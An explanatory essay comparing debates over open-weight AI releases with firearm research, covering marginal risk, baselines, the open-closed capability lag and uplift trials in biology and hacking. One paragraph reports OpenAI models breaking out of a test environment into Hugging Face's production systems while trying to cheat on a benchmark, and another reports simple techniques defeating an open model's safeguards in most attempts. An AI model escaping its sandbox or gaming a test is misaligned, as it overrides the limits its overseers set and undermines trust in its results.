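# Estimating the net harm or benefit of releasing dual-use AI capabilities: what firearm research teaches

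## Open AI releases, the firearm dispute and the question they share

A developer that has trained an AI model must decide who may use it and on what terms. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People can use a closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, only through a service that its developer controls. The developer of a closed model can monitor use, block requests and shut accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this to the copies that other people run.

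Some of the strongest AI models can help one person break into a computer system and help another secure it. Publishing the weights of such a model may therefore both cause and prevent harm, and companies, researchers and governments disagree about which effect is larger. American researchers have argued since the 1990s over a similar question, whether guns in civilian hands cause more violence than they prevent. That dispute has produced surveys, statistical models, an official review and many errors, all of which can inform anyone estimating the net effect of releasing AI models.

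### The terms, with one example

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code are free for any use. Most releases called "open source" are below the most open level because the developer withholds the data and the training code. The weights matter most for questions of harm. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that weights are the key to repurposing a model and that licence terms do little to prevent it. They cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

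Developers also cannot undo an open release, though they can open a closed model later. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can share it again.

A dual-use capability can be used for harm as well as for protective or ordinary purposes. For example, a program that searches software for flaws might find that an overlong message to a common web server will overwrite part of the machine's memory, and then write such a message. The people who maintain the server software can use the message to confirm the flaw, then repair the code and send out the fix. A criminal who runs the same program can use the same message to take over servers whose owners have not yet installed the fix.

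Judging the release of this program requires estimating what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use the program in 100 break-ins over the following year, but would have managed 70 of these anyway with older tools. The release caused the other 30. Suppose too that defenders use it to repair flaws that would have led to 50 break-ins if left alone, but that they would have prevented 30 of those anyway by other means. The release prevented the other 20. The net effect is 30 − 20 = 10 extra break-ins. This estimate is right only if both the harm and the benefit exclude what would have happened anyway. An analyst who makes that correction only for the harm gets 30 − 50 = −20 and wrongly concludes that the release made people safer, while one who makes it only for the benefit gets 100 − 20 = 80 extra break-ins.

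Writers on AI policy call the 30 in this example the marginal risk of the release, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and models allow. Nobody has a settled figure for actual models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones.

### The firearm dispute

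In the 1990s several American researchers argued that guns in private hands prevent more crime than they enable. They reasoned that a victim can often end an attack by showing a gun without firing it, and that an offender may leave all passers-by alone if he cannot tell which ones are armed. The best-known version of the claim concerned right-to-carry laws, which entitle any qualified adult in a state to carry a concealed handgun. Lott and Mustard (1997), in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*, studied US counties from 1977 to 1992 and found that these laws deterred violent crime without raising accidental deaths. They estimated that if the remaining states had adopted such laws in 1992, the country would have avoided about 1,500 murders a year, along with more than 4,000 rapes, 11,000 robberies and 60,000 aggravated assaults. The National Rifle Association and politicians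 across the country soon cited the finding to argue against gun control.

Public-health researchers studied guns as they would any other cause of injury. They compared households or regions that had more guns with those that had fewer, and counted deaths, including suicides, which studies of crime leave out. In much of this work, a gun at home appeared to be mainly a danger to the people who lived there. Others in public health directly disputed claims that guns protect people, as in *Myths about Defensive Gun Use and Permissive Gun Carry Laws* (2000), published by the Berkeley Media Studies Group. A weakness of the comparisons is that people who already feel in danger may be the ones who buy guns, so danger may lead to gun ownership as well as result from it.

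A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed both literatures and reported in December 2004. *Data on Firearms and Violence Too Weak to Settle Policy Debates* (2004), the National Academies' announcement of the report, summarizes its conclusions. The committee found no credible evidence that right-to-carry laws, by then in force in 34 states, either raised or lowered violent crime. Studies with similar methods and data had reached opposite results. Research had linked gun availability to gun suicide but could not establish whether one caused the other. Work on defensive gun use had produced "widely divergent findings", and nobody had thoroughly checked how accurately people answer surveys about it. Much of this uncertainty came from the lack of a credible record of who owns guns.

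The committee left open whether the laws had an effect. Aneja, Donohue and Zhang (2012) recount that 15 of its 16 academic members judged the research inadequate to decide the matter, while one thought the committee's own regressions showed that the laws reduced murder. The dispute has continued since.

### Positions on open release

Supporters of open release argue that it helps defenders, speeds research and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Their broadest joint statement is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July 2026 amid reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The 25 original signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI,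 so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that outsiders can examine an open model for flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200 signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

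The letter makes only a general case for defenders, but Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives specific reasons. Defenders outnumber attackers and own far more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means, so they gain less from a new tool than defenders, who are losing and have strong reason to adopt it. Saxe adds that AI able to deceive people in writing has been widely available for a few years and has not transformed attackers' operations. These arguments concern who adopts a tool and how fast, and they are weaker if defenders don't do the work.

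Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Open models would still have that benefit even if attackers gained more than defenders in computer security, but the harm to security would have to be weighed against it.

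Opponents of unrestricted release stress that it gives attackers a tool nobody can take back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised this concern in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, a reply to the letter. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei accepts that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He rejects the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case.

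Others have put the fear more strongly. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained it. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button" and warn that the lack of widespread catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

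Both supporters and sceptics of open release can cite an incident from July 2026. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Supporters can point out that a developer's own models did the damage during its own test, and that Hugging Face then turned to an open model to analyse the attack because questions about it set off the security filters of closed ones. Sceptics can answer that the episode showed what such models can do, and that this is a poor reason to give them to everyone.

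Many people on either side would accept that the answer depends on how capable the model is. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to determine whether openness adds risk. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, in which a developer opens a model only as far as the evidence of its safety allows. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the non-profit-minded enterprise Concordia AI and for Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model GLM-5.3. They limit their framework to models near the frontier to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem. For these models, they want the capability level that triggers concern to be lower than for closed models,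 because providers of closed models can reduce some of the risk through monitoring and restricted access.

Advances in capability can also make people less sure of a position they have already taken. Nathan Lambert, whose publication Interconnects AI signed the letter, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released with open weights, since a month with GLM-5.3, which he judged comparable, had changed little in public view. After a wave of critical flaw disclosures, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that he still largely held this view but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" described an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software.

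### Likenesses and differences

A right-to-carry law covers every adult who meets its conditions, and anyone with an internet connection can download an openly released AI model. No one can reliably sort the recipients by intent in either case.

Use is mostly hidden as well. In 2004, a National Academies committee reported the objection to collecting data on gun ownership that some people, especially those who use guns illegally, will always be reluctant to say they own one. The committee answered that researchers in fields such as health care have found ways to collect sensitive data while protecting privacy, and it called for research on whether this could work for guns. Tse and colleagues describe a similar problem for developers of open-weight models, who cannot observe how people use the weights, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus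 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this "unmonitorable misuse".

Protective benefits often go unrecorded. A robber who stays home appears in no police file, and a server whose owner fixed a flaw in time keeps running. In its summary of the firearm evidence, the National Academies estimated that guns injure and kill tens of thousands of people each year, but said that guns deter or repel "an unknown number" of acts of violence. Two of the most cited surveys put defensive gun uses at about 116,000 and about 2.5 million a year, according to the National Academies' *Firearms and Violence* (2005).

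Models differ from guns first in how easily they can be copied. Someone has to make and sell each gun, whereas another copy of a model costs almost nothing. Altered copies are just as cheap, so one person who removes a model's safeguards can pass the result to many others. Tse and colleagues note that the largest models still take substantial hardware and expertise to run and retrain, which for now concentrates this risk among well-resourced actors. Copying also helps defenders, because one repair protects every machine whose owner installs it, while a gun, deterrence aside, protects only the people near its owner.

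States adopted right-to-carry laws at different times over many years, so researchers could compare states that had such a law with states that did not. They cannot make the same comparison for a model whose weights become available across the world at once. Developers also cannot recall the weights after release, while a legislature can repeal a carry law, though the guns people bought under it remain.

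AI models also change far faster than guns. Lott and Mustard's data ran from 1977 to 1992, and handguns did much the same thing at the end of that period as at the start. In February 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors examined automated flaw-finding, the capability in the example above, and judged the marginal risk from open models to be low, but warned that this might not last as capabilities and defences changed (summarised in Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). By October 2026 Lambert was describing an exponential rise in discovered vulnerabilities, and open models trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, about marginal risk in general, that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even when each one adds little.

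Finally, the worst outcomes differ in scale. Gun deaths in the United States occur in thousands of separate events every year, enough for researchers to calculate a rate and track changes in it. The engineered pandemic that Amodei fears could kill far more people in a single event, and researchers have no series of earlier cases from which to estimate its likelihood.

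## Choosing what the release is compared with

The net effect of 10 in the break-in example depends on what would have happened without the program. The developer might have published nothing or sold access to the same model through a closed service, or a rival might have released a similar model first. An analyst has to choose among these alternatives before looking at any data, and the choice determines much of the answer.

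### Three questions about guns and three about models

People who ask whether guns cause harm may be asking about the effect of one household's purchase, of a state's law, or of the total number of guns in the country, and each of these questions needs its own answer.

Researchers study gun purchases by comparing households that own a gun with similar households that don't. Both live among the same burglars and police, so the comparison misses any effect guns have on the whole town. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a town without guns 10 households in 1,000 suffer an injury from crime each year. Half the households then buy guns, and burglars start to carry guns too. Now the rate is 12 in 1,000 for armed households and 16 in 1,000 for unarmed ones. A researcher who compares the two groups correctly finds that owning a gun cuts a household's risk by a quarter, yet the town's average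 has risen from 10 to 14. If burglars instead avoid the whole town because they can't tell which houses are armed, unarmed households benefit as much as armed ones, and the comparison shows no protection.

A right-to-carry law changes who may take a handgun into public places. People who already own guns can start carrying them, so the law may affect street crime without increasing the number of households with guns. Even if Lott and Mustard were right about these laws, a family could not infer that keeping a gun at home would make it safer. The National Academies committee reached no firm conclusion about the laws, but that does not show that the total number of guns makes no difference. To study that, researchers would have to compare places or periods with many guns to those with few.

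A developer deciding whether to publish one model is roughly like the household deciding whether to buy a gun, because it must take everyone else's models as given. A rule for all developers corresponds to the state gun law, and the total stock of open models corresponds to the total stock of guns. One difference is that a household's purchase barely changes a country's stock of guns, whereas releasing a model well ahead of other open ones can change what every attacker and defender in the world has available.

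The effect of a rule also depends on who has to follow it. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot. The strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind the best closed models than Kimi was, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). An American ban on open weights would have removed Ergo, but criminals could still have used Kimi, the better model. A rule that Chinese developers also followed would have affected both attackers and defenders much more.

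### The marginal-risk framework

Much of the later work on open releases takes its method from the February 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. Members of the group had introduced the idea in a policy brief two months earlier. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), they invited people to think about the risk of open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies".

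The group was reacting in part to research that lacked this comparison. In October 2023, researchers at MIT examined what a malicious user could learn from open language models about making pandemic pathogens, and concluded that developers should avoid spreading model weights. They did not check how much of the same information was on the internet. Stanford HAI notes that when RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI did check, participants with a language model did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. Those results applied to the models of the time.

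The 2024 paper adapts threat modelling, the practice by which security engineers work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps, which the authors applied to automated flaw-finding:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The authors considered lone hackers, small groups and states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed software malformed input until something breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit. They also need only one working flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them.
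3. Describe the defences that exist without open models. Defenders could run the same tools on their own software, layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, and pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add. The authors knew of no malicious users who had successfully automated flaw-finding with an open model.
5. Work out how easily defenders could counter the added risk. Language models had already extended the coverage of a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
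6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

This is why they rated the marginal risk as low. But when they applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but anyone could now adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no expertise could then run it on a phone. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They took this to mean only that those studies, on their own, had not demonstrated added risk.

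The low rating for flaw-finding relied partly on a lack of known cases, which is weak evidence when developers cannot see how people use open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this difficulty in tracking use as an obstacle to cost-benefit analysis. The framework also cannot weigh risks against benefits or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model, as the paper that introduced it acknowledges. In the break-in example, it would count the 30 added break-ins but not the 20 prevented ones.

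The idea gained support quickly, and by January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness in marginal terms. Its definition of marginal risk allows for a release that lowers a risk. Tse and colleagues would decide how much testing an open model needs by comparing it with the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive evaluation, with outside audits, one that equals them would get standardised tests, and one well below them would get lighter checks.

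They also criticize how developers apply the idea. Most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline, and a comparison made on the day of release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because users go on to modify the model. They want developers to test again after any material change, such as a change to the training data or to the tools a model can use. One weakness of their own scale is that a model well below the closed frontier may still be far better than any other open model, and would then be the best tool available to a criminal whom the closed services turn away.

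### Four baselines for one release

The table extends the break-in example, again with invented numbers. The rows differ only in the alternative to publishing. In every row, criminals use the published model in 100 break-ins over the following year, and defenders use it to prevent 50.

| What would have existed instead | Break-ins anyway | Prevented anyway | Break-ins added | Break-ins newly prevented | Net effect |
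|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The internet and older tools, with no AI models | 40 | 5 | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| Existing open models | 70 | 30 | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| The same model as a safeguarded closed service | 75 | 45 | 25 | 5 | +20 |
| The same weights from a rival six months later | 85 | 40 | 15 | 10 | +5 |

The internet alone was a sensible baseline in 2023, when few people had a capable model. An analyst who uses that baseline now blames the newest release for break-ins that criminals could already carry out with last year's models. The internet baseline is better suited to estimating what AI models as a whole have added.

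Existing open models are the natural baseline for a developer choosing between publishing its weights and doing nothing, and OpenAI included them when it tested its open-weight gpt-oss models before release. But a developer can often offer the model as a closed service instead. Comparing release with that option changes both the estimated harm and the estimated benefit, because the service's safeguards stop some criminals, and many defenders can use the service as well as they could have used the weights.

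How much the safeguards stop has to be measured. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safer, since users can get past their filters too and a request to find flaws may come from a defender or a criminal. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and their result covers only the techniques they tried. An evaluation of the previous version, GLM-5.2, by the non-profit SaferAI also suggests that open models' safeguards stop little. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the testers found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models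 on hacking and biology tasks, but it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks they set.

A closed service may also suit defenders less well than the table assumes. Users can run an open model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, which matters to a company with secret code. If defenders therefore prevented only 32 break-ins through the closed service instead of 45, publishing the weights would prevent another 18, and the net effect in that row would fall from 20 to 7.

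### How far open models trail closed ones

An analyst who uses a rival's release as the baseline has to forecast when it will come. Measurements of the lag between open and closed models help. Testers measure the lag by finding when a closed model first scored about as well as a given open model.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking ability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as reverse engineering. On these tasks GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks on their own. One attack has 32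 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and they lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, reached a similar figure. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model equal to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking ability and to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability.

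In October the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies GLM-5.3 as the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking tests. The model scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March at 157 and GPT-5.5 from April at 162, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Epoch's estimate is higher than AISI's July range, but the two groups used different tests and models, so the difference is not evidence that the gap widened. In December AISI judged that the gap had broadly held. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model whose weights were released in November with a closed model from June.

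The measured lag also depends on the kind of test and the day of measurement. The undated analysis *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain part of the difference. On general ability, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grew because 29 days passed without a better open model, while the model and the closed score it had matched stayed the same. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

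Defenders can use the lag to prepare. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. The risk can still rise if the lag stays the same, because the capabilities that become available after each lag are greater than before.

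An open model that matches an older closed one may also be much cheaper. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved reliably, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28. Criminals who could afford only a few attempts with the closed model could make dozens with the open one. An analyst who treats equal test scores as equal access would miss this difference.

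### If a rival would publish six months later

The lag between open and closed models is only an indirect guide to how long a rival open model would take to appear. If Moonshot had kept Kimi's weights private, attackers and defenders would have had to wait for another open model of equal ability. By Raschka's measure, closed models took 84 days to improve from the level of Amazon's Ergo to Kimi's. Amazon might therefore need about three months to match Kimi if it improved at the same rate, though another company might get there sooner. The wait might be longer if open developers learn from each other's published models, because withholding Kimi would then slow their progress.

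Suppose the rival publishes six months later. In the break-in example, publishing adds 30 break-ins a year and prevents 20 compared with existing open models. Over six months, it adds 15 and prevents 10, a net increase of 5. Once the rival publishes, attackers and defenders would have the same capability with or without the first release, so its direct effect stops. An analyst who overlooked the rival would count a net increase of 10 break-ins every year, or 30 after three years, instead of 5.

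The developer cannot be sure that a rival will publish. If there is a 50% chance that nobody else ever does, the expected total over three years is halfway between 5 and 30, or 17.5. Harm may also be spread unevenly over the year, with most of it falling in the first six months if defenders need that time to repair the most serious flaws.

If two developers are both ready to publish the same capability this week, each can excuse its own release by truthfully claiming that it changes almost nothing, because the other will publish anyway. But if both held back, there would be 10 fewer break-ins a year. A government with authority over both should therefore compare both publishing with neither publishing. If one developer is abroad and outside the government's authority, the government should include that developer's release in the baseline.

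### When small increases add up

Suppose five developers publish in turn, and each model raises the risk by 10 percent over the previous open model. If the risk starts at 100, it goes to 110, 121, 133, 146 and finally 161. Each developer can correctly report an increase of 10 percent, and each would pass a rule that allowed up to 15 percent. Together they have raised the risk by 61 percent rather than 50, because each increase applies to a level that earlier releases had already raised.

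The problem comes from moving the baseline forward with every release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues both warn about such accumulation. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the trend calls for a different threshold. An evaluator could also report the change since a fixed reference point, such as the open models available on a certain date, alongside the change since the last model.

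Using only the fixed reference point would mislead the evaluator. The fifth developer added about 15 of the 61 points, and withholding its model would not have removed the other 46. With an older reference point, other things will also have changed more, including closed models and defences.

Protection can compound in the same way. If each of the five models lets defenders prevent 10 percent more break-ins than the last, they will prevent 61 percent more than before the first model. An opponent of open release who measured harm from before the first model but protection only from the fourth would compare a 61 percent increase in harm with a 10 percent increase in protection. A supporter could do the reverse.

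## How much access adds to one person's ability to do harm

Once an analyst has fixed the baseline, the simplest thing to measure is the difference that a gun or an AI model makes to one person. For guns, this might be how much bringing a handgun into the home raises someone's chance of dying violently. For AI, it is uplift, or how much having the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Firearm researchers have had to infer the difference from people who chose to buy guns, while AI researchers can assign access at random.

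### Guns in the home

The best-known household study is *Gun Ownership as a Risk Factor for Homicide in the Home* (Kellermann, Rivara and colleagues, 1993). It used a case-control design, which compares people who have suffered some outcome with people who have not and looks for earlier differences between them. The cases were people killed in their own homes in the counties around Memphis, Seattle and Cleveland between 1987 and 1992. For each victim, the researchers interviewed someone who had known the person, then found a control of the same sex, race and age group in the same neighbourhood. This produced 388 matched pairs.

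About 45 percent of the victims' homes had a gun, compared with 36 percent of the controls' homes. After adjusting for drug use, earlier fights in the home, arrests, renting and living alone, the researchers estimated that a gun in the home multiplied the odds of a homicide there by 2.7. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.6 to 4.4. Nearly all the added risk came from killings by relatives and partners, for which the odds were 7.8 times as high as in homes without a gun. The researchers found no sign that guns protected people against intruders.

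The main criticism was selection bias, since people may buy guns because they are already in danger. Adjusting for past fights and arrests removes some of this bias, but it can't account for unrecorded dangers, such as a threat from a former partner.

False answers could matter too. If one in five gun-owning control households denied having a gun, the true share of control households with guns was about 45 percent, the same as among the victims. In an earlier check by Kellermann's group, nearly all of a few dozen registered handgun owners admitted to having a gun, but people with unregistered guns may be less open. The criminologist Gary Kleck also pointed out that many killers bring their own weapon, in which case the victim's gun may have had nothing to do with the death.

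In *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California*, Studdert, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used records instead of interviews. They linked the state's records of legal handgun sales to voter rolls and death records, and followed 26.3 million adults who had no handgun on record at the start. Over up to 12 years, about 676,000 of them bought one. Men who owned handguns died by suicide at 3.3 times the rate of men who did not, and women who owned handguns at 7.2 times the rate of women who did not.

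Selection is still possible, because some people buy a gun when they are already suicidal. The rate of gun suicide was highest just after the first purchase, which fits this explanation. But 52 percent of gun suicides among owners happened more than a year after that purchase, and those are harder to explain by a plan made at the time. If owners were simply more suicidal than other people, one might also expect them to have a higher rate of suicide by other methods, and they did not. This check is only partial, since a suicidal person who has a gun may use it instead of another method.

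That possibility is an example of substitution. If every owner who died by gun suicide would otherwise have died by another method, guns would have added no deaths. Evidence about people who survive self-harm makes complete substitution unlikely. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 studies and found that only about one person in 15 had died by suicide nine or more years after an episode of self-harm.

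Studdert's group also studied homicide among people who owned no handgun but lived with someone who did. Their 2022 paper, *Homicide Deaths Among Adult Cohabitants of Handgun Owners in California, 2004 to 2016*, covers 17.6 million adults, about 595,000 of whom began living with a handgun owner during the study. People living with handgun owners died by homicide at 2.3 times the rate of adults in homes without a recorded handgun (confidence interval 1.8 to 3.1). They were fatally shot at home by a spouse or partner at about seven times the rate of the comparison group, and 84 percent of those victims were women.

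The victims in this study had not bought the gun, so their own fears are a less likely explanation for its presence. The buyer's character could still explain the link between guns and homicide, because a man who is violent towards his partner may be more likely to buy a handgun and also more likely to kill her, with or without one. Some comparison homes must also have held guns the state had no record of, which would tend to hide part of any real effect. About 13 in every 100,000 people in the study died by homicide over the study period, so even a doubled risk is small for any one household.

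### The same intent with a deadlier tool

An attacker with a gun is more likely to kill than an equally angry and determined attacker with a knife. Criminologists call this the instrumentality effect. Sceptics reply that people who mean to kill choose deadlier weapons, so the weapon may only be a sign of intent.

Braga and Cook (2018) avoided part of this problem by comparing guns with other guns. In *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury in Criminal Assaults*, they examined shootings in Boston from 2010 to 2014 and could establish the calibre, roughly the width of the bullet, in 367 cases. Compared with a small-calibre gun, the odds that the victim died were 2.3 times as high with a medium-calibre gun and 4.5 times as high with a large-calibre one. Calibre had no clear relation to the number of wounds, their location on the body or the circumstances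 of the shooting, which suggests that people with larger-calibre guns were not more determined or better shots.

By one estimate, Boston would have had about 40 percent fewer gun homicides if the same attackers had used only small-calibre guns. This assumes that attackers with smaller guns would not have fired more often to compensate. The estimate also comes from a non-randomised comparison in a single city.

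An AI model might have a similar effect on people who are already criminals. A thief who would have stolen data from one small company using older tools might, with the same motive and hours of work, steal it from ten using a good model. An analyst who counts only the people who turn to crime because of a model will miss this added harm.

### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, researchers give some participants access to an AI model. The control group has only what it would have had without the model, usually the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, normally a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, and the researchers compare how many people in each group succeeded, or how well they did.

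The RAND and OpenAI studies found no significant benefit from language models in written tests of planning and knowledge. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) compared the viability of attack plans that teams wrote. *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (OpenAI, 2024) compared the accuracy of 100 participants' answers.

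A person can write a good plan and still be unable to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore tested novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which could otherwise have blocked answers the models were able to give.

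The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modeled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they used a virus that is not known to cause disease. Staff taught them only safety. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6 percent, that interval corresponds to a success rate with models of about 1.6 to 17 percent. The trial therefore can't rule out that models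 more than doubled novices' chances of success or cut them by three quarters.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. Experts and experienced forecasters, asked separately, had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The trial found no significant difference in its main result, but this does not show that the models provided no uplift.

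The models showed some sign of helping with easier goals. Of the participants with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, for 21 of them a larger share of the model group reached the step. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. But the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

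Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models gave usable instructions for routine work but often made mistakes on tasks that needed more analysis, which a novice would have trouble noticing.

Uplift looks much larger when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

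The two results are compatible, since knowing the right answer is only part of doing laboratory work. But a policy-maker who saw only the 4.16 would judge the danger very differently from one who saw only the 0.79. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. The novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' ability, and better software or more practice might change that.

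### What random assignment gains and what trials miss

Firearm researchers cannot ethically give handguns to randomly chosen households and compare deaths, so they have spent decades arguing about whether gun owners differ from other people in ways that nobody recorded. In the laboratory trial, the groups differed at the start only by chance, in skill, motivation and everything else. Selection therefore cannot explain a difference in their results except through chance imbalances, which the confidence interval allows for.

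The random draw makes only the full groups comparable. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the model group's advantage in growing cells was larger than in the full groups and statistically significant. But the people who kept coming may have differed between the groups, for instance if access to models helped some discouraged participants continue.

Researchers running AI experiments can also choose the baseline, which they can't do with gun ownership in a town. Hong's team compared novices who had the best closed models, without their usual filters, with novices who had only the internet. This measures what AI in general added for novices in 2025. To measure what a new open model adds, researchers could give the control group the best existing open model instead.

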